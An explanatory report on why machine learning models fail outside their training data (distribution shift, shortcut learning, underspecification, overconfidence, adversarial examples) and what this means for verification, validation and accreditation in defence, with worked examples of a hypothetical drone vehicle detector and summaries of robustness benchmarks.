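# Brittleness in machine learning models and its consequences for verification, validation and accreditation in defence

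## What do brittleness, verification, validation and accreditation mean?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Programs made this way often do well on inputs that resemble the examples and badly on inputs that do not, a weakness engineers call brittleness. This matters to armed forces, which buy such programs to find vehicles in photographs or sort intelligence reports and then use them in places and seasons that the examples may not cover. Defence organisations have long put computer simulations through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) before relying on them. Verification checks that a simulation matches its specification, validation checks that it matches the real world closely enough for the job, and accreditation is approval for that job by someone with the authority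 to give it. How well these checks work for programs that learned their rules is a newer and harder question.

In a hypothetical case, an army wants software that marks each photograph from a drone as "military vehicle" or "no military vehicle". Its engineers collect 20,000 photographs over a desert range, half of which show a military vehicle, and analysts attach the correct answer, called a label, to each. The engineers then choose a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and a single parameter generally has no plain meaning in terms of the problem.

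Training adjusts the function's parameters, over many passes through the pictures, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. If x is a picture, y its label and f the function, training reduces the average penalty for a gap between f(x) and y as far as it can over the training pictures. The finished function is the model. A model can score well on its training pictures by memorising them, which is called overfitting, so the engineers hold some pictures back. They train on 16,000, use 2,000 to compare versions of the model, and keep the last 2,000 unused until the end for the held-out test. The detector gets 96% of those right, and with 2,000 pictures, chance differences in which ones were selected move that figure by only about a percentage point.

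The unit then deploys to a snowy region. The detector gets 61% right on a set of photographs from there. Half of them again contain vehicles, so random guessing would get about 50%.

The 96% was a sound estimate of how the detector performs over that desert. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, p(x, y), which gives the chance of meeting each combination of picture and label. The distribution behind the training examples is the training distribution, and a held-out test estimates the error rate under it. The estimate carries over to the field only if the field has the same distribution. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that test pictures almost always come at random from the same pool as the training pictures, so the test cannot show whether the field's distribution is the same. Operational data often come from a somewhat different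 distribution, or an entirely different one, according to *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, which Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, wrote for military evaluators. Any such difference is a distribution shift. An input that is unlikely under the training distribution, such as a snowfield, is out-of-distribution, or OOD. When the shift builds up over time after a model enters service, engineers call it drift.

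### Three kinds of shift

The distribution p(x, y) can be split into p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y), where the bar means "given". Each kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the correct label for a given picture, stays the same. For example, an analyst would still label a tank on snow as a tank. The learned function can fail on that picture because it had no snowy pictures to fit and may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as dark track marks on pale sand.

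Label shift changes the class frequencies p(y), while the pictures within each class look the same. Suppose that on the balanced desert set the detector flags 97% of the pictures with a military vehicle and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which gives the 96% above. The same detector is then used over a quieter stretch of the desert, where one picture in 100 shows a military vehicle. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 contain one, and the detector flags 97 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that do not. The function has not changed and its accuracy is still 95%, but it is a much worse tool for an operator who has to act on its alarms, because only 97 of the 592 are right, or 16%, against 95% on the balanced set.

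Concept shift changes p(y|x) itself. For example, every truck of a certain type on the range might have belonged to the army, while in the north a road-repair firm uses the same type, bought as surplus. The same picture should then be labelled military on the range and civilian in the north. More photographs from the range would not help, because their labels would be wrong for the firm's trucks.

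In practice, a move from one region to another usually involves all three, and a single drop in the score does not show how much each contributed.

### What counts as brittle

Lohn describes a component as brittle if it works very well within some bounds but breaks readily outside them. This report uses the word in that sense, where the bounds are on the inputs and breaking means a sharp loss of performance. The desert detector meets both conditions.

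Both parts matter for telling brittleness from its neighbours. A detector that gets 70% right over sand, snow and forest alike is inaccurate, and there is nothing brittle about it. Robustness is a matter of degree: how far performance holds as inputs move away from the training data. What Brown and colleagues ask for is "graceful degradation", a slow decline as the inputs become stranger. A detector that went from 96% over sand to 90% over scrub and 84% over snow would fall short of perfect robustness, but it would decline gracefully. (Usage varies. In the guidebook the Department of Defense ties robustness to worst-case performance, the ability to avoid unacceptably bad results whatever the input.)

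Bias is a different fault from brittleness. The guidebook uses the word for outputs that consistently favour some identifiable groups over others. A face recogniser can be biased without any distribution shift, for example if it misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often on photographs just like those it learned from. Bias and brittleness can share a cause, since a group with few examples in the training data is close to being out-of-distribution.

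The Department of Defense guidebook defines brittleness more narrowly than this report does. Under its definition, a model is brittle when very small changes in its inputs produce sharply different outputs. This covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get them wrong. If a trivial change in lighting can change the model's answer, testers also cannot repeat a field trial exactly, because they cannot reproduce the input down to the pixel. The guidebook's definition leaves out a model that is consistently and confidently wrong across a whole snowfield. This report's two-part definition covers both kinds of failure, provided that "outside the bounds" includes inputs just outside them as well as those far outside.

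The bounds of acceptable performance are harder to state for many learned models than for an aircraft. An aircraft has an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions, such as altitude, speed and weather, in which it is meant to work. Its behaviour inside that envelope mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. With many learned models, according to the guidebook, the limits of acceptable performance occur intermittently throughout the space of inputs rather than around its edge, and in most cases no theory predicts where. A model described as "reliable in desert conditions" may therefore still fail on some inputs from those conditions.

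Lohn doubts that neural networks clearly meet either half of his definition. For the first half, he compares their error rates with those that safety standards allow. The least demanding standard he lists for aviation software allows at most one failure per thousand hours. A classifier that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet it. In 2020, the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, chose the right category on the first attempt slightly under 90% of the time. By that standard, the models did not perform well even within their bounds.

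For the second half, Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that hide part of the scene, at ten strengths each. He then tested five image classifiers from the mid-2010s on them without retraining. Accuracy often fell gradually, though it fell more suddenly for some combinations of model and damage. Lohn concludes that such models are less brittle than their reputation suggests.

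His first point seems right, so "good within some bounds" has to be judged for a particular job. His second point is less convincing for a case like the detector's. Each of his degradations varies one measurable property of a familiar picture, whereas a move to the north changes the background, the light, the paint on the vehicles and the nearby objects all at once. He also said the decline resembled that of human viewers, but he did not test people himself and relied partly on earlier work in which people outperformed machines on most manipulations. His results do establish that "sharp" has no agreed threshold. A claim that a model is brittle is only worth testing if it specifies the bounds, the performance inside them and the size of the drop.

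### The official definitions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, contains the definitions that govern American defence practice. The Department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, and newer manuals use that name (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). "The Department" below refers to it under either name. The instruction covers models, simulations and their associated data. The definitions are easiest to follow when applied to a simulation, such as a program that computes how a tank would look to a drone's camera in falling snow.

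Verification is the process of determining that the simulation and its data accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications. If the design document specifies an equation for how snowflakes scatter light, a verifier checks that the code solves that equation correctly. Verification does not check whether the equation describes real snow well.

Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The validators would compare computed images with photographs of real tanks in snow. The intended use matters because a picture that is good enough for training a drone pilot may be too crude for testing image software. In the instruction, a specific intended use is a detailed statement that covers the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation, and the kind of output they want from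 it.

Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose". The accreditation authority, which can be an organisation or a person, examines the evidence and decides whether to permit that use. Verification and validation instead produce findings, which can be partial or a matter of degree.

"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning, which causes confusion. The 2,000 pictures that the engineers used to compare versions of the detector are a validation set in this sense. Such a set helps developers tune a model and avoid overfitting, and Brown and colleagues say it is usually 10 to 20% of the training data. The pictures come from the same desert as the rest of the data, so a high score on them is not evidence that the detector is valid, in the instruction's sense, for use in the snow.

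The broad ideas of verification and validation also apply outside simulation, but accreditation is harder to carry over. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, part of a systems engineering handbook, Pullum says their high-level definitions do not change when part of a system is learned. This report therefore uses verification to mean checking that a thing was built as its specification says, and validation to mean determining how well a thing represents or serves the real world for a stated use.

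### Two senses of accreditation

The first difficulty is that the word "model" has two meanings. In the instruction, a model is something that represents a thing or a process, whether physically, mathematically or in some other logical form, so the simulated tank is a model. To a machine learning engineer, a model is the function produced by training. The guidebook warns readers not to confuse the two.

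Suppose the Department wants to buy a drone that contains the detector. The drone first goes through developmental testing, while its design is still changing. Government test teams look for faults, measure the drone's capabilities and limits, and pass the results to the engineers and programme managers. In operational testing, a separate operational test agency tries the drone under realistic conditions and judges whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for the Department's acquisition staff, calls for stressing a system at least to the limits of its expected mission profile, and for some systems past normal operating limits. The drone may also need other approvals, such as airworthiness and safety certification and, if it is an autonomous weapon, a special review.

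Formal accreditation comes in if the testers cannot wait for a blizzard and run the detector on simulated snow instead. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires a simulation that supplements live data in this way to go through the VV&A procedures of the instruction and of a companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). Older guidance from DOT&E, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has the test agency carry out its own assessment before it accredits the simulation. The accreditation covers the simulated snow and not the detector, which is the system under test.

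The detector's sensitivity still affects that decision. Learned models can respond to fine detail that people and older software ignore. The Department of Defense therefore cautions in the guidebook that a simulation already accredited for driving conventional software needs further work before it can drive a learned system. That work may be expensive and may fail.

The two routes are not fully separate. The guidebook interprets the instruction as calling for VV&A of learned models and the data used to develop them, and it tells developmental testers to expect to take part. The instruction's wording allows this interpretation, since it applies to models and data that support the Department's "processes, products, or procedures". However, it defines validation in terms of how accurately something represents the real world, which suits a simulation of a tank better than a learned model that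 sorts photographs. The guidebook also offers guidance to test teams, with fuller treatment to follow once policy and standards have developed. On a cautious reading, formal accreditation clearly covers simulations used as evidence, but whether it covers learned models is unsettled.

People in the field also use "accrediting" more loosely. When they talk of accrediting a detector for convoy protection, for example, they mean that someone in authority has accepted it for that job. This sense is useful too, because people make such decisions whether or not they are called accreditation in the paperwork. Below, "formal accreditation" means a decision under the instruction, and the discussion of defence rules uses only that sense. "Accreditation of a learned model" means any official decision that the model is acceptable for a stated purpose, whatever the rule or name. The discussion of what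 an accreditation can cover, and of when it lapses, uses this wider sense.

### Why learned models strain all three steps

Verification needs a specification to check against. In Lohn's example of ordinary automatic braking software, the designer decides in advance how the car should respond to each radar reading and speed and writes those decisions into code, which a reviewer can compare with the design. A learned system derives its logic from patterns in the training data, as the Department of Defense notes in its manual on testing such systems. The army can specify that its detector must find 95% of military vehicles, but it cannot write down the correct output for every possible arrangement of pixels, which is why it needed the 20,000 examples. In a 2019 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, which Pullum summarises, engineers named this as one of the main difficulties of machine learning.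 They called it the lack of an oracle, meaning a reliable source of right answers to test against. A reviewer can still confirm that the training program has no bugs and that the file on the drone is the one that passed the tests, but these checks don't show how the detector will behave on a new picture.

Validating the detector requires knowledge of the world that evaluators lack. Someone who validates a simulation compares it with a referent, the instruction's term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing simulated. The detector's referent would have to be the full range of scenes it will meet, with the likelihood of each. Brown and colleagues observe that the true distribution is often unknown, especially when there is an opponent, and that the error from guessing it wrongly is hard to quantify. Collecting more pictures only partly solves the problem. Pullum writes that there are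 no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough, and that size is not sufficient because the data must also cover the conditions in which the system will operate. An enemy who learns what the detector relies on can also change those conditions quickly, for example by repainting vehicles.

Accreditation is for a specific purpose, and that purpose can change. If the detector is approved for cueing analysts over desert, sending the unit north changes its use even though the code stays the same. If the engineers then retrain it on snowy photographs, the model changes too, and it may get some desert pictures wrong that it used to get right. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that frequent updates and retraining make accreditation particularly burdensome, because someone has to judge which new applications and revised models need validating again.

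## Why do learned models fail outside their training data?

Training fits a model to one distribution, and the usual mathematical guarantee about its error rate covers only that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest form of that guarantee. Let e be the detector's true error rate under some distribution, and ê its error rate on n independent pictures from that distribution. Then, for any margin t,

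P(|ê − e| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 2,000 held-out desert pictures, the chance that the measured error is off by more than three percentage points is at most 5.5%, however complicated the detector is. The inequality behind this bound no longer holds between two different distributions, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the standard guarantee therefore fails too.

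### A weaker guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what can still hold. They consider a source domain S, which supplies the labelled examples, and a target domain T, where the model will work. Each domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for labelling them. For every function h in the class that training chooses from, they prove that

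error in T ≤ error in S + ½d + λ

The first term on the right is the familiar one, 4% for the desert detector.

The second, ½d, is a distance between the two sets of inputs as the class of functions registers it. Take any two functions in the class and find how often they give different answers over the desert, then how often they do so over snow. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½d. (The authors call d the HΔH-divergence.)

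The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of desert error and snow error that any single function in the class achieves, so it is small only if one function can work well in both places. Concept shift increases λ. If the surplus trucks from the previous section appear in 20% of the pictures in both places and look identical, a function that classifies them correctly in one place misclassifies them in the other, so λ is at least 0.2.

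To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. The detector's error rate in the snow is at most h*'s error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the snow than in the desert, where they can disagree only when one of them is wrong. Together, these facts give the bound. The hypothetical detector had 39% errors in the snow, so ½d and λ must add up to at least 0.35 for it, but the bound does not determine how much each contributes.

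Engineers can approximate the theorem's distance between the two domains using only unlabelled pictures, by training a second classifier to tell the domains apart. The better that classifier does, the further apart the domains are. Estimating λ, however, requires labels from both domains, which the army lacks before it deploys.

For large neural networks, the bound is nearly uninformative. A network can easily tell sand from snow. If the class contains one function that outputs "vehicle" for every snow picture and no sand picture, and another that never outputs "vehicle", the two always agree over sand and never agree over snow. Then ½d is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The version for finite samples adds a term that grows with the class's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. With a capacity of a million, on the scale the theorem uses, and 20,000 unlabelled pictures from each place,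 that term alone is about 130, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Later bounds take the same form, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that they inevitably contain a term for the distance between the domains.

A model can still work outside its training data even when the bound is useless. A detector that relied on the vehicle's outline might do well in the snow. Many functions fit the desert pictures, and how the detector performs in snow depends on which of them training produces.

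### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates shortcuts with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured one of these rules over the others.

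The same thing happens with real photographs. Networks trained on cows on grass have failed to recognise cows on beaches, and networks have labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used this to predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differ between hospitals.

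A shortcut can be the best possible solution to the training problem rather than a result of sloppy learning, as a simplified version of the army's detector shows. Suppose the detector has only two cues, the background and the outline of the object. Churned ground suggests a military vehicle and smooth ground suggests none, and over the desert range this background cue agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. The outline agrees with the label in 85%. Half the pictures contain a military vehicle, and for a given label the two cues err independently.

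When the two cues agree, following either gives the same answer. The background is right and the shape wrong in 14.25% of pictures (0.95 × 0.15), and the reverse is true in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85), so the cues conflict in 18.5% of pictures. The background is right in 77% of those conflicts, so the rule with the fewest errors always follows the background and ignores shape. Adding a million more photographs from the same range would not change this result.

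When the detector is moved to a new place, fresh snow may cover churned and smooth ground alike, so the background agrees with the label only half the time. Or the army may park on paved yards while farm tractors churn the fields, so the background agrees with the label in only 10% of pictures.

| Rule | Held-out desert test | Background uninformative | Background misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% | 10% |
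| Follow the shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

An engineer who chooses the model with the better held-out score will choose the one that relies on the background. The bottom row assumes that shape is just as reliable in the new place, but snow on a hull could well make it less so. Still, shape is the better rule once the background's agreement drops below 85%.

A model learns a shortcut this way only when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended cue does. If shape in the example had agreed with the label 99% of the time in training, the best rule would have followed shape whenever the two cues disagreed.

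Real networks can come close to classifying objects by their background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the training waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs. It scored 97.3% on new pictures, weighted to the proportions of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also reports 60% for the minority pictures under ordinary training.

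The network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised these exceptions, since what it learned from them carried over so poorly to new pictures. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit the exceptions, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst combination.

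The researchers pasted in the birds and chose the 95% themselves, so Waterbirds cannot show how common or strong shortcuts are in practice. The other two data sets in the same paper are more natural. In the first, a network judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% of the time in the worst group, and fewer than 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. In the second, a model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. It was right 82.5% of the time on average and 65.7% in the worst group. It may have relied on words such as "never", which the people who wrote the training examples often used in contradictions.

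Checking each group separately can still hide a failure, because a group's score is an average, just as the overall score is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) keeps the Waterbirds groups but changes the mix of species inside the minority group. Most of the existing methods in the comparison then lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. One method that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 35%.

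### Many models with the same score

In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and position predicted the label equally well, so the data did not determine which one the network would use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently on other kinds of data, the trained model's behaviour there depends on arbitrary details of the training run.

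Their clearest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Suppose it is 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both fit the early data, and more careful fitting cannot distinguish them. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of under 5%.

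To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using identical data and code. Only the random seed differed, which determines such things as the starting values of the parameters. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other images. They then stress-tested the copies on ImageNet images with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

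| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard pictures did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of standard pictures of the same kinds of object.

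On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 copies lost 56 points on average, and the loss varied by a few points either way depending on the seed. So most of the drop was common to all the copies, and underspecification accounts for the spread around it. But D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed is a mild way to search for alternative models, and the full set of equally good models may differ by more.

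The spread was wider in a test of language models. The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times and adapted each version to a task 20 times, which gave 100 models. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, all the models did about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether the models used gender as a shortcut. For each profession, they compared how similar a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model.

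In another experiment, ten eye disease classifiers differed only in the random seed used for their final stage of training. They performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type absent from that data. The test set for the new camera type held only 287 photographs, but the extra variation was larger than chance would readily explain.

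D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the failure in the worked example, where the background rule is best on the training distribution and every run should therefore end up with the same defect. With underspecification, a robust model may exist among the equally good ones, but the training procedure has no way to select it. A team that retrains its detector on the same pictures with a new seed may therefore get the same held-out score but a different weakness.

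### Confidence far from the data

A detector that fails in the snow is less dangerous if it reports low confidence there, because an operator can then disregard its doubtful answers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks, a very common kind, can report high confidence on inputs far from their training data.

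A classifier usually computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. Because each region is convex, the input cannot return to a region it has left, and because the number of regions is finite, it eventually enters one and stays there.

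From that point on, the scores change linearly with α, and the lead of the top class over the others grows without limit. With two classes, a lead of 1 means a confidence of 73%, a lead of 5 means 99.3%, and a lead of 10 means 99.995%. For almost every direction, the confidence approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the region, so the network's confidence is highest where it has no data. By contrast, radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples, approach equal confidence in every class as α grows.

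Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so even a change from desert to snow moves an image only a finite distance from the training data. Their measurements are more relevant. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs and lorries. Its average top confidence was 95% on new pictures of the same kind, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 83% on smoothed random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the new CIFAR-10 pictures would also have let through 78% of the house numbers.

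The effect varies, and for a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence on noise averaged only 46%. But when the researchers searched for noise that would raise the confidence, they reached nearly 100% with every ordinarily trained network they tried.

Hein and colleagues concluded that rescaling a network's confidences afterwards cannot fix its overconfidence far from the training data, and that only a change to the network's design can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one such change, an extra output class whose score provably dominates the others far from the data. This removes the overconfidence at great distances, but the proof applies only in the limit, so it does not cover ordinary photographs such as the house numbers.

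### Adversarial examples

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker. To make an adversarial example, an attacker works out how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score of a wrong class, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has about 150,000 values to change. Suppose for simplicity that the score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size. Random changes would mostly cancel out, but the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they all raise the score. Together they move it nearly 400 times as much as a typical random change of the same size. This is why a network can tolerate visible noise and still fail on an alteration too small to see.

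The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why networks are so sensitive to these particular patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns do help predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has altered every picture to lower it as much as the rules allow. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

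In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) imperceptibly altered each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class they had chosen, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", which would look like a mistake to a person. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures.

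The faint alterations must therefore carry information about real cats, because almost nothing else in the collection connected the pictures to their labels. A follow-up that the paper cites found that visible features gave away a small amount of information about the labels. A stricter version of the experiment ruled out that explanation by relabelling the pictures according to a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled a cat. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

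On this account an adversarial example is closely related to a shortcut, because in both cases the model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data. A shortcut fails when the model is moved to a new place where the cue and the label are no longer linked, whereas someone making an adversarial example breaks that link on purpose. The account also explains why an alteration designed against one network often fools another, since both have learned similar cues from similar data. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the army's detector if he can train a similar one.

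Earlier researchers thought adversarial examples were accidents. Some attributed them to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where almost any point may lie close to a boundary between classes. Others attributed them to overfitting to a limited number of examples. These accounts do not easily explain the relabelling experiment, because a second network should not be able to learn to recognise cats from an accident of the first.

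But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every case, and they cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature. These examples do not transfer between networks, and no network can learn the task from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained parameters, and argues for distinguishing them from attacks that use features of the data. D'Amour and colleagues give a mathematical example that looks much like a bug. In a simplified network with random internal weights, they construct a small shift of the inputs that triples the error of one trained model. The same shift barely affects a second model that has the same held-out error but was trained with different random weights.

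The useful patterns may also be less invisible to people than the 2019 account suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would assign to adversarial pictures. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the pictures. The paper also raises the possibility that some of the patterns are artifacts, which would make their predictive value harder to interpret.

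Retraining with a new seed may remove a bug, and may also create others, but it will not remove a feature that is present in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that vulnerability will persist as long as such features exist and training does not discourage their use.

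## How is brittleness measured?

An evaluator measures brittleness by testing a model on inputs outside its bounds and comparing its score with the held-out score. For the desert detector, the evaluator could add artificial fog to the held-out pictures, search for the faint alteration that lowers the score most, or take new pictures further north. A detector that copes with one of these changes may fail under another, so the result depends on which test the evaluator chooses.

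### Artificial damage

The easiest test to set up uses software to damage pictures that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard collection of such pictures, ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 types of damage to ImageNet's held-out pictures, each at five strengths. The types include sensor noise, motion blur, fog, falling snow and JPEG compression.

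Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on damage of type c at strength s. Its corruption error for that type is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) for the network / Σ_s E(s, c) for AlexNet

AlexNet, a network from 2012, is the baseline because some types of damage are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than extra brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and a lower score is better.

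A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clean pictures wrong, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% wrong at the five strengths of fog. A newer network gets 24% of clean pictures wrong, and 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85% wrong in fog. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every strength, and its corruption error is 280/350, or 80%. But fog adds a total of 160 percentage points to its errors over the five strengths, against 130 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 160/130, or 123%.

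Real networks have shown a similar pattern. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the mCE fell only to 76.7%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness changed little and, if anything, declined. The relative measure is closer to brittleness in the two-part sense because it isolates the drop in accuracy, but an operator who has to work in fog would still prefer the newer network because it makes fewer errors on corrupted pictures overall.

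Both measures average over the five strengths, so neither shows where the decline happens. Brown and colleagues recommend that military evaluators instead plot a robustness curve, with performance on one axis and the size of the disturbance on the other. They would favour the model that tolerates the largest disturbance before its performance drops below the required level, even if it scores slightly worse on clean pictures. Such a curve quantifies the bounds of acceptable performance, but only for one kind of disturbance.

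Artificial damage is useful as a test because it leaves the scene and its label unchanged, so any drop in performance must come from the damage. However, it is less realistic than a change in the scene itself. ImageNet-C adds falling snow to an otherwise unchanged picture, so a detector tested on it could still rely on the sand and the churned tracks. Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to disturb the real scene where they can. In a test of speech software, for example, a person would repeat a phrase over actual background noise, rather than the evaluator just adding noise to the recording.

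A companion collection, ImageNet-P, comes closer to the Department's narrower definition of brittleness, in which tiny changes in input produce different outputs. Each of its short sequences shows a picture that changes very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the network changes its answer. A detector that labels every tank as a tractor in all frames would get a perfect score, because flip probability measures consistency rather than accuracy.

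### The worst small change

Random damage shows how a model does on average. To measure its worst case, an evaluator takes the part of an attacker. She sets a limit b on the size of the alteration, often the largest permitted change to any one pixel, and counts a picture as correct only if no alteration within the limit makes the model get it wrong:

adversarial accuracy = share of pictures (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most b

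Nobody can try every δ, so software searches for a harmful one. Suppose the detector gets 1,920 of its 2,000 held-out pictures right and the search finds a harmful alteration for 1,500 of those 1,920. Its adversarial accuracy is then at most 420 in 2,000, or 21%, and may be lower because a better search might find harmful alterations for more pictures. Brown and colleagues describe a curve obtained in this way as a lower bound on robustness, which is true only if the search found the worst alteration each time. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences, so evaluators should treat a high score with suspicion.

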